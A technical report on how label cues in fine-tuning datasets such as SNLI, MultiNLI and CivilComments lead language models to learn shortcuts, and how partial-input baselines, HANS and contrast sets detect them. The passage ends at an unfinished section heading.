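# Detecting and correcting dataset shortcuts in fine-tuning data for language models

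## Why training on average loss rewards shortcuts

Developers often adapt a pretrained language model to one task by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples with correct answers. If a surface feature of the text often occurs with a certain answer, as the word "never" does with "contradiction", the model can lower its error by learning this association without fully learning the task. It then fails on texts where the feature doesn't predict the answer.

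In this report, a label cue is a surface feature that appears with a label in a dataset more often than the task warrants, and a shortcut is a label cue that a trained model relies on. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) found research on the same problem under the names "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behaviour", the last after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioner's face.

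### One task and three datasets

Much of the research on text concerns natural language inference (NLI). A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

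That example comes from the instructions for the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The corpus has 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are photo captions from an existing collection. For each caption, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote one hypothesis to fit each label. About 2,500 workers took part. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers labeled the pair again, and in 98% of those cases at least three of the five people, including the original writer, agreed.

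Williams, Nangia and Bowman built MultiNLI the same way but with more varied premises, taken from ten genres including government reports, telephone conversations and fiction (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). A total of 387 workers wrote the hypotheses for its 433,000 pairs. Four other workers relabelled each development and test pair, but the training pairs were not relabelled and have only the labels their writers intended.

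*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) shows that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of a contradiction in both datasets. In SNLI, generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" go with entailment, and clauses that give a purpose go with neutral. The sample answers in the SNLI instructions contain "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Such cues, which annotators create by the way they write or label examples, are called annotation artifacts.

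CivilComments differs in that its text comes from real online forums and wasn't written for a dataset. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1.8 million comments that crowd workers rated for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that would make someone want to leave a conversation. For 450,000 of the comments, workers also marked which identities the text mentions, such as a gender, a religion or a sexual orientation. These mentions are the cue, since 28.4% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. Most researchers use the version with 269,038 training comments in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues.

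### What the average leaves out

Standard training adjusts the parameters θ of a model until its mean loss over all n training examples is as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here x is a text, y its label, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label. Average-loss training is formally called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula doesn't include how a model reaches its answers, so two models with the same mean loss are equally good by this standard, whatever features they use.

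To see what the mean conceals, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided each dataset into groups. A group consists of the examples that share both a label and the presence or absence of a cue, such as "entailment with a negation word". With three labels and one cue, MultiNLI has six groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. The mean loss is then a weighted sum over groups,

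$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} \, L_g$$

where n with the subscript g is the number of examples in group g and L is the mean loss within it. Each group counts in proportion to its size. A group with 1% of the examples can cost a model at most one percentage point of average accuracy, even if the model gets every one of them wrong.

*WILDS* defines 16 overlapping groups for CivilComments, one for each pairing of one of eight identities with the label "toxic" or "not toxic". A comment that mentions several identities belongs to several groups, and one that mentions none belongs to no group. If the groups were split only by identity, a classifier could flag harmless comments about one identity, miss toxic comments about another, and still have the same accuracy on both groups.

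### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentence pairs, 500 labeled contradiction and 500 labeled entailment. The word "never" occurs in 475 of the contradictions and 25 of the entailments. A rule that predicts contradiction when "never" appears and entailment otherwise is therefore correct for 950 pairs, the 475 contradictions with the word and the 475 entailments without it.

A model that uses only the word "never" to classify pairs gets 950 of 1,000 right, an average accuracy of 95%. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it gets all 25 entailments with "never" wrong, and all 25 contradictions without it.

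The cue alone also removes most of the loss. The usual loss for classification is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. A model that uses only the cue minimizes this loss by giving 95% probability to the label that the cue indicates. Each of the 950 ordinary pairs then has a loss of 0.05, and each of the 50 exceptions has a loss of 3.0. The exceptions contribute 0.15 to the mean loss, which totals 0.20. Random guessing would give 0.69, so the cue removes about 70% of the loss before the model has compared a single hypothesis with its premise. Most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions, so training still puts some pressure on the model to fix them. But fixing them can reduce the mean loss by only 0.15, and it requires the model to learn the hard part of the task.

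A second model might ignore the cue and compare the sentences, and be right 90% of the time in every group. If its confidence matches its accuracy, its mean loss is 0.33. By the formula, it is worse than the model that relies on the cue, which is right 95% of the time on average but always wrong in its worst group.

A neural network can use both sources of information, but combining them doesn't correct its errors on the exceptions. If reading errors occur independently of the cue, the cue is right and the reading wrong in 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%, of all cases, while the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%. When the two conflict, the model with the lowest average loss therefore gives the higher probability to the cue's label, and worst-group accuracy stays at zero. The model favors the reading only when it becomes more reliable than the cue, here above 95%. This suggests that a stronger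 model may stop relying on a weak shortcut without any special correction, but would still follow a cue that agrees with the label 99% of the time.

More data of the same kind would not help either, because a million examples with 50,000 exceptions give exactly the same averages. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) observed in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that opportunities for shortcuts in real datasets also persist as the data grow by orders of magnitude.

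An experiment on BiasedSST closely matches this arithmetic. The dataset consists of film reviews labelled positive or negative, with the word "so" added to the start of 95% of the negative training reviews and 5% of the positive ones. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, report that a model trained on average loss had 95.1% average accuracy but 2.15% accuracy on the worst group.

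The learning process, which the arithmetic leaves out, may make the problem worse. According to Steinmann and colleagues, average-loss training tends to find the feature that is easier to learn, and a single word is easier to learn than an inference between two sentences. They add that training can favor a shortcut even when its cue is not the easier feature.

### Negation words in MultiNLI

Natural cues are weaker and rarer than planted ones. The table gives the number of MultiNLI training examples by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The counts are from Wu and colleagues and match the training set that Sagawa and colleagues made. That set is smaller than the official one because Sagawa and colleagues pooled the official training and development sets, reshuffled them, and kept half for validation and testing so that even rare groups would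 have enough test examples.

| Label | Negation word | No negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 |
| Total | 14,671 | 191,504 |

Of the 14,671 examples that contain a negation word, 11,158 (76%) are labeled "contradiction". Among examples without one, 30% have that label, close to the one third expected by chance. A negation word therefore helps predict the label, but its absence hardly helps at all. How strong the cue appears also depends on how broadly negation is defined. Williams and colleagues used a parser to tag negation of any kind and found it in 31% of their development pairs. Only 48% of those pairs were contradictions. They already suspected that their baseline models were using negation as a predictor.

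Only 7% of the hypotheses contain one of the four negation words, so a model cannot do the task with this cue alone, unlike in the worked example. A rule that answers "contradiction" when it finds a negation word and "entailment" otherwise would be right on 38% of the training examples, against 33% for always answering "entailment". Any model with respectable accuracy must be using something else on most pairs. The cue can still cause errors in small groups. The 1,521 entailments with a negation word make up 0.7% of the data, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose 0.7 points of average accuracy.

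Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on these examples. Its test accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group. After twenty passes over the training data, however, it was at least 99.9% accurate on that data in every group. This complicates the account so far, because the network had fitted the exceptions too, and by the formula there was nothing left to correct. The likely explanation is that a large network can rely on the cue in general and memorise the exceptions one by one, which does not help with new ones. When training stopped after three passes, the gap also appeared in the training data, where accuracy was 91.5% on average and 78.6% in the worst group, but worst-group test accuracy was practically the same, at 66.0%. Methods developed from 2019 onwards to train for the worst group had to work both with and without a gap in training accuracy.

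The 17-point gap is consistent with a shortcut but does not prove one. A low score on a group can also mean that its examples are harder, and entailments with a negation may well be harder to judge than those without. *WILDS* gives the same warning about comparing accuracy across different sets of data.

### Why held-out data does not reveal the problem

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to hold back part of the data and test the model on it. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split puts the cue into both parts at the same rate. In the worked example, the model that looks only for "never" would score about 95% on held-out pairs too.

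To illustrate this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data perfectly, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on held-out pictures with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned location, which the researchers discovered only when they moved the objects and its accuracy fell to chance.

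Checking the labels more carefully does not help, because, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, artifacts do not make any single example incorrect. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" does contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. The problem is how often certain wording appears with each label across the dataset, which four more annotators cannot see by looking at one pair at a time. MultiNLI has a second test set from genres absent from the training data, but workers wrote its hypotheses under similar instructions, so the same cues appear there.

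Average accuracy can also hide poor worst-group performance when developers use held-out data to choose training settings. Wu and colleagues report results for average-loss training on MultiNLI with and without group labels in the data used for that choice. Without the labels, average accuracy was only slightly lower (81.9% versus 82.4%), but worst-group accuracy was 7.5 points lower (60.4% versus 67.9%). A developer who tracked only the average could have missed the worst-group difference.

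Counting words in a training file is enough to establish a label cue, but establishing a shortcut requires testing the trained model on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Borkan and colleagues did this with an early version of Perspective, a public service that scores comments for toxicity. They used 77,000 simple artificial sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates around 50 identity terms. For each term, they compared harmless sentences containing it with toxic sentences containing other terms. The classifier scored the toxic sentence higher in practically every comparison for "male", but in only 43% of comparisons for "homosexual".

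## 2017 to 2019: label cues found by hiding part of the input

In 2017 and 2018 researchers began to look for label cues by hiding the part of the input on which the task depends, training a classifier on the rest, and checking how often it could still predict the label. Unlike word counting, this method doesn't require researchers to guess which words to count.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea of hiding part of the input to the Story Cloze Test, in which a system reads a four-sentence story and picks the right ending from two. In 2017 one team reached the best accuracy at the time using only the writing style of the endings, without the story. NLI datasets seemed vulnerable to the same shortcut because crowd workers had written the hypotheses.

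### How workers wrote the hypotheses

Under the MultiNLI instructions for non-fiction, workers wrote one sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation in the premise, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect". Williams and colleagues wrote five versions of the instructions for different kinds of text, each with its own sample sentences. Bowman and colleagues warned SNLI workers not to reuse one sentence for many premises, after some had done so. But Poliak and colleagues point out that the procedure did not reward workers for writing less obvious hypotheses.

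MultiNLI workers wrote over 1,000 hypotheses each on average, so a quick recipe could save a lot of effort. Gururangan and colleagues inferred several such recipes from the wording:

- For entailment, workers made the premise vaguer. A guitar became an "instrument", and an exact number became "some" or "at least".
- For neutral, they added a detail that the premise leaves open, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a superlative ("favorite") or a reason starting with "because".
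- For contradiction, they negated something or put the person to sleep, since "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo. Even "cat" became a cue, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

The recipes also affected the length of the hypotheses. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

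*Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that annotation artifacts start in the instructions that dataset creators write. The name is slightly unfair to the workers if they were copying what they had been shown. The phrase "animals outdoors" in the SNLI instructions fits this account, but the instructions can't explain the cues "sleeping" and "nobody", which appear nowhere in the sample sentences.

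### The audit step by step

A classifier that sees only part of the input is a partial-input baseline. For NLI it usually sees the hypothesis without the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the audit in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training set.
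4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

A model that sees only part of the input is usually compared with a rule that always predicts the most frequent label, which is right about a third of the time in SNLI and MultiNLI. If the model is clearly more accurate than this rule, the visible part carries information about the label.

Training a new classifier is essential because a finished NLI model was not trained on inputs without a premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) warns that if the premise is removed, such a model's answers could reflect the unfamiliar input as much as any cue.

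Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of single words and adjacent word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most frequent label. The cues in MultiNLI worked almost as well on new genres, where accuracy was 52.3%, as on genres that also occur in the training data, where it was 53.9%. Always guessing the most frequent label gets about 35% on both.

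Stronger classifiers predict labels more accurately from partial input. The gain is small on SNLI, where Feng and colleagues reached 70.1% with BERT. On MultiNLI, Elazar and colleagues reached up to 61.7% with T5, a larger pretrained model. A partial-input score therefore depends on the classifier and is a lower bound on how much the visible part reveals about the label.

### Ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues ran the audit on ten datasets with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence word by word. The table gives test accuracy for every dataset except MultiNLI, for which it gives accuracy on development data from the same genres as the training data.

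| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates about the role of a person or thing in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Computer-generated statements | 62.6% | 57.3% |
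| FN+ | The premise with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | The premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Existing sentences changed by rules | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | The premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most frequent label on six datasets. Its gains relative to that baseline were largest on the two datasets for which workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. But the six also include SPR and FN+, whose hypotheses were not written by people, so other processes can leave cues too.

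In FN+, the cue was probably whether the hypothesis was grammatical. Automatic word replacement turned "That is the way the system works" into sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", which the premise does not entail. Poliak and colleagues manually checked a sample of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others.

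In SPR, by contrast, the hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and anyone can guess which is true without a premise. The model had learned something about the world, which is hardly an artifact, but the dataset still often fails to test inference from one sentence to another. Researchers therefore need to explain a high partial-input score before calling it a defect.

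The DPR score, by contrast, is surprisingly low. A typical hypothesis is "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", and the task is to decide whether "dogs" is the right replacement for "they". The model did no better than guessing, even though the hypothesis contains everything needed to answer. This result shows a limitation of the model and is very little evidence about the data.

### Finding the words that give the label away

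The audit detects that a cue exists without identifying it. To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label l occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)} = \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The right-hand form divides the label's share among hypotheses with the word by its share among all hypotheses. PMI is zero if the word carries no information about the label, positive if the label is more common with the word, and negative if it is less common.

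In the MultiNLI counts from the previous section, contradictions make up 76% of the hypotheses with at least one of the four negation words and 33% of all hypotheses. The ratio is 2.28, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 0.83. For entailment, the shares are 10% and 33%, which gives a PMI of −1.17.

Rare words distort this ranking. A word that occurs in three hypotheses, all of them contradictions, has a PMI of 1.10, the highest possible with three equally common labels, even though the pattern could easily be chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every word-label count. This gives the rare word counts of 103, 100 and 100 and lowers its PMI to 0.02, while that of the negation words falls only from 0.83 to 0.81. The z-statistic, which researchers began using in 2021, addresses the same problem with a significance test.

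Even the words at the top of the list are uncommon. "Because" occurs in 4.1% of neutral hypotheses in MultiNLI, and "nothing" in 1.4% of contradictions, so the classifier's accuracy must come from many cues combined. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested this by collecting patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that went with one label more than half the time. In SNLI, "tall human" was neutral in 99.7% of cases and "in this picture" went with entailment in 96.4%. A classifier given only these patterns reached 64.4% on SNLI, where fastText reached 67.2%, and 52.9% on MultiNLI, where fastText reached about 53%. Short phrases that a person can read therefore accounted for nearly everything fastText had learned.

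*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) still found the same negation cues, using a variant of mutual information on word pairs. The pair "nobody is" was always labelled as a contradiction.

The cue words are hard to remove even when they are known. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word in entailed and neutral hypotheses, where it becomes a cue for those labels. Some of the associations also reflect valid inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". Gururangan and colleagues preferred balancing the words across labels to deleting examples.

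### The writer as a cue

Some cues are specific to individual workers. If one worker tends to write correct answers in a certain style, a model can learn that style, and a random train-test split will not reveal this. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for such cues in MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

Prefixing each example with an identifier for its writer raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The increase on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant.

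A model can use the writer's identity only if it can recognise the writer from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to pick out the five most productive workers in each dataset and scored it by F1, which combines how many of a worker's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that worker. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA. On OpenBookQA it scored 0.8 for one worker who wrote 24% of the dataset. On MultiNLI every score was below 0.5.

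The researchers then tested BERT on examples from workers who had written none of the training data. For five small groups of OpenBookQA workers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half the groups.

Geva and colleagues tested whether new workers had simply written harder questions by moving 10% to 30% of a held-out worker's examples into the training set, keeping the set's size constant. If the questions were just harder, adding a few of them should have made little difference. Accuracy rose quickly on both question-answering datasets, by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked examples of the worker's style. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI, which has more writers and a more even distribution of work. The cues there seem to be habits that most workers share. Geva and colleagues recommend putting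 different workers in the training and test sets, which would expose personal habits but not shared ones.

### A low score does not clear a dataset

By 2019 researchers were also treating a partial-input score near chance as a sign that a dataset was sound. Feng and colleagues built two counterexamples from SNLI.

In one dataset, every example appears three times with a different label each time, and the name of the label replaces the premise. A hypothesis-only classifier sees the same sentence with three conflicting labels and can only guess, while a model that sees the premise can read the label there. A premise-only classifier would expose this shortcut, so the other dataset uses code words to split the answer between the two sentences. A in the premise and B in the hypothesis mean entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. B, D and F also go with other labels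 when the premise has a different code word, so neither sentence alone gives any information about the label, but the two code words together always determine it.

Real data contain milder versions. BERT's accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6% when Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise. It therefore solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". In the captions, children near a camera tend to be smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. That is debatable, since a camera is some evidence about the scene, but the model is certainly not using the rest of the premise.

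Word overlap is a clearer example. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A classifier that is given only one of the two sentences cannot detect this cue. HANS, the best-known test of trained NLI models, later targeted it.

The mistaken inference is still common. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two 27-billion-parameter language models, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the data are robust against simple artifacts. The scores are weak support for that conclusion, because a model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing gets an F1 of about 17% on three balanced labels, whatever cues the hypotheses contain. Ruling out even simple cues requires training the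 classifier on the hypotheses, and this would still not test for cues that involve both sentences.

### A high score does not convict a model

Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether full NLI models use the cues. They called a test example "easy" if fastText had classified it correctly from the hypothesis alone and "hard" otherwise. The best of three full models, DIIN, got 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples right but 72.7% of the hard ones. On MultiNLI, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

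The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but the hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons. Since fastText scores 0% on them by construction, a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be getting a good deal of information from the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise. They chose 300 SNLI examples that a simple model had classified correctly, most of which were likely to contain cues, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a green field, so they moved the girl to the Sahara, and the new premise entailed the hypothesis. A model that uses only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before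 and be wrong.

RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on ordinary SNLI and gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes. For changes from neutral to entailment, it did so in 42% of cases. The average over all six is 73%, compared with 91% on the normal test set. Some of that difference may come from disputable labels, since the two researchers did not always agree on the edited examples. The results show that the model does not ignore the premise, though a cue may sometimes override it. Srikanth and Rudinger describe partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs".

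Elazar and colleagues replaced handwritten edits with an automatic test that they could run on many datasets. In pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction, they replaced the premise with one from a random other example. The new premise usually has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so the correct label is almost always neutral, and a model that uses the premise should change its prediction. On RTE, a small NLI dataset with weak hypothesis cues, fine-tuned models changed their predictions in 97% to 100% of cases. On MultiNLI, they changed them in only 47% to 82%.

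Stronger label cues do not always make models less attentive. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet models trained on the full input still changed their answers over 95% of the time. Whether a label cue becomes a shortcut depends on the dataset, and the size of the partial-input score does not predict it.

The same problem can arise without fine-tuning. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the swapped MultiNLI pairs when its prompt contained no solved examples. Including three solved examples for each label reduced this to 62%, although accuracy on normal pairs improved. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the dataset.

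The swap test misses models that rely on word overlap, which pass easily because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. It also doesn't work on SNLI, where two random captions often seem to describe the same man or woman, and only 70% of the swapped pairs that Elazar and colleagues checked were neutral.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) later applied the distinction between a cue being present in the data and a model using it to language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. To test whether a judge follows a cue, the study moves the cue elsewhere in the record of the agent's work and leaves the error in place.

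### Hypotheses written by language models

Many developers now generate training data with language models instead of hiring crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions that SNLI workers received. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of the SNLI training premises. The researchers then trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses from each source.

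| Writer of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| SNLI crowd workers | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

In a hand-checked sample, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of those in SNLI, so bad labels do not explain the high scores. GPT-4's examples were good individually but repetitive. "Swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated, usually as a contradiction. The fuller version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), reports that a simple classifier needed only ten words to exceed 60% accuracy on each model-written dataset, while on SNLI a ten-word classifier barely beat always predicting the most frequent label.

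The models' hypotheses also contained some of the same label cues as hypotheses written by people. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, well above its 72% on SNLI itself. The models probably didn't copy SNLI, because their hypotheses had few words in common with the SNLI hypotheses for the same premises. Several of the words that revealed the label appear in the instructions, including "There" for GPT-4, "catch" for Llama 2 and "couch" for Mistral, which supports the view that instructions introduce cues.

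All these figures come from 2023 models and a single prompt, with no filtering of the output. Varying the prompts or filtering the output might well weaken the cues. But a dataset from one model and one prompt resembles a dataset written entirely by one worker, and the results on OpenBookQA suggest that models trained on such data can generalise badly.

Hiring people no longer guarantees human-written text either. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The true share may be higher, because detection is unreliable and researchers with more than five years' experience reported the problem more often (60%). It could also be lower, because researchers who worry about the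 problem were probably more likely to respond. The most common signs were a recognisable AI style and unusually fast work, and 32% of the 44 had noticed close similarity between different workers' answers. Most of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them in the data without any special treatment.

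## 2019 to 2020: tests of which cues a trained model uses

Finding a label cue in the data does not show whether a trained model relies on it, and neither does high accuracy on ordinary held-out examples. Starting in 2019, researchers therefore wrote test examples that a model following the cue would answer differently from a model comparing the sentences.

### HANS

One of these tests, HANS, targets word overlap between premise and hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MultiNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. They found 2,158 entailments and 261 pairs that were not entailments. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model could get these 133 right by learning negation as a second cue while still relying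 on word overlap.

The researchers expected models to learn one or more of three rules, each a special case of the one before. For each rule, the table gives a pair on which the rule fails and BERT's accuracy after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

| Rule | Pair on which the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
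| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

HANS has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. Each rule has ten templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model couldn't succeed by rejecting absurd hypotheses such as "The book read the student". They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction.

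The low scores are better evidence of a shortcut than the gaps in the previous sections, which could also mean that some examples are harder. Difficulty alone should push a model towards guessing, which would give 50% on HANS. BERT's low scores were far below that, so it was making the same mistake systematically. People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their errors had no such pattern. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 75% on the entailments and 77% on the other pairs, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

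BERT misclassified every pair whose hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Earlier research had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the model probably had the grammatical information, but that it hadn't learned from MultiNLI how to use it for inference.

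To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS. BERT might have memorised the templates, so they repeated the training with some left out. It still got all the subject-object swaps right without having trained on any. But when the training data contained passive premises only in non-entailed pairs, its accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently learned from the added data to treat a passive premise as a cue for non-entailment.

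HANS scores can also differ widely between models trained on the same data with the same settings. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *UNMASK* (2026) found a similar spread on the overlap pairs that are not entailments, where three runs of BERT averaged 9.5% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Comparisons of correction methods on HANS therefore need several runs.

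### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues edited real test examples from ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), whereas HANS consists of artificial sentences about doctors and actors. Experts, mostly the datasets' creators, made small changes to each text that usually changed the correct label. For example, they made a negative film review positive by changing its description of the gags from "copious" to "hilarious" and saying that the film created a deep connection with its audience. Much of the original wording remains, so a model that relies on cues in that wording will tend to repeat its old answer.

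A contrast set consists of an original example and its edited versions. The researchers measured accuracy and consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edit right. Scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that someone else had edited.

| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited | Model consistency |
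|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 78.8 |
| Quoref: whom or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: how does a passage apply to a new case? | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 17.6 |

People did almost equally well on both versions of IMDb, so harder examples are very unlikely to explain the model's 9.6-point drop. On Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points, so difficulty may explain part of the model's 15.1-point drop.

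The score fell most on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset that requires counting and arithmetic, from 79.9 to 54.2. The model scored 67.5 on edits that added reasoning steps, which would make a question harder for anyone, but only 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events. Crowd workers had usually asked about events in the order the paragraph mentions them, so the model did worst where a known cue pointed to the wrong answer.

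For most datasets, an edit took an expert one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Sentence parsing took about 15 minutes per example because the experts had to redraw the grammatical structure. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the test would then target that model's quirks. They recommend that dataset creators publish contrast sets with each new dataset.

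### Why better pretrained models do better

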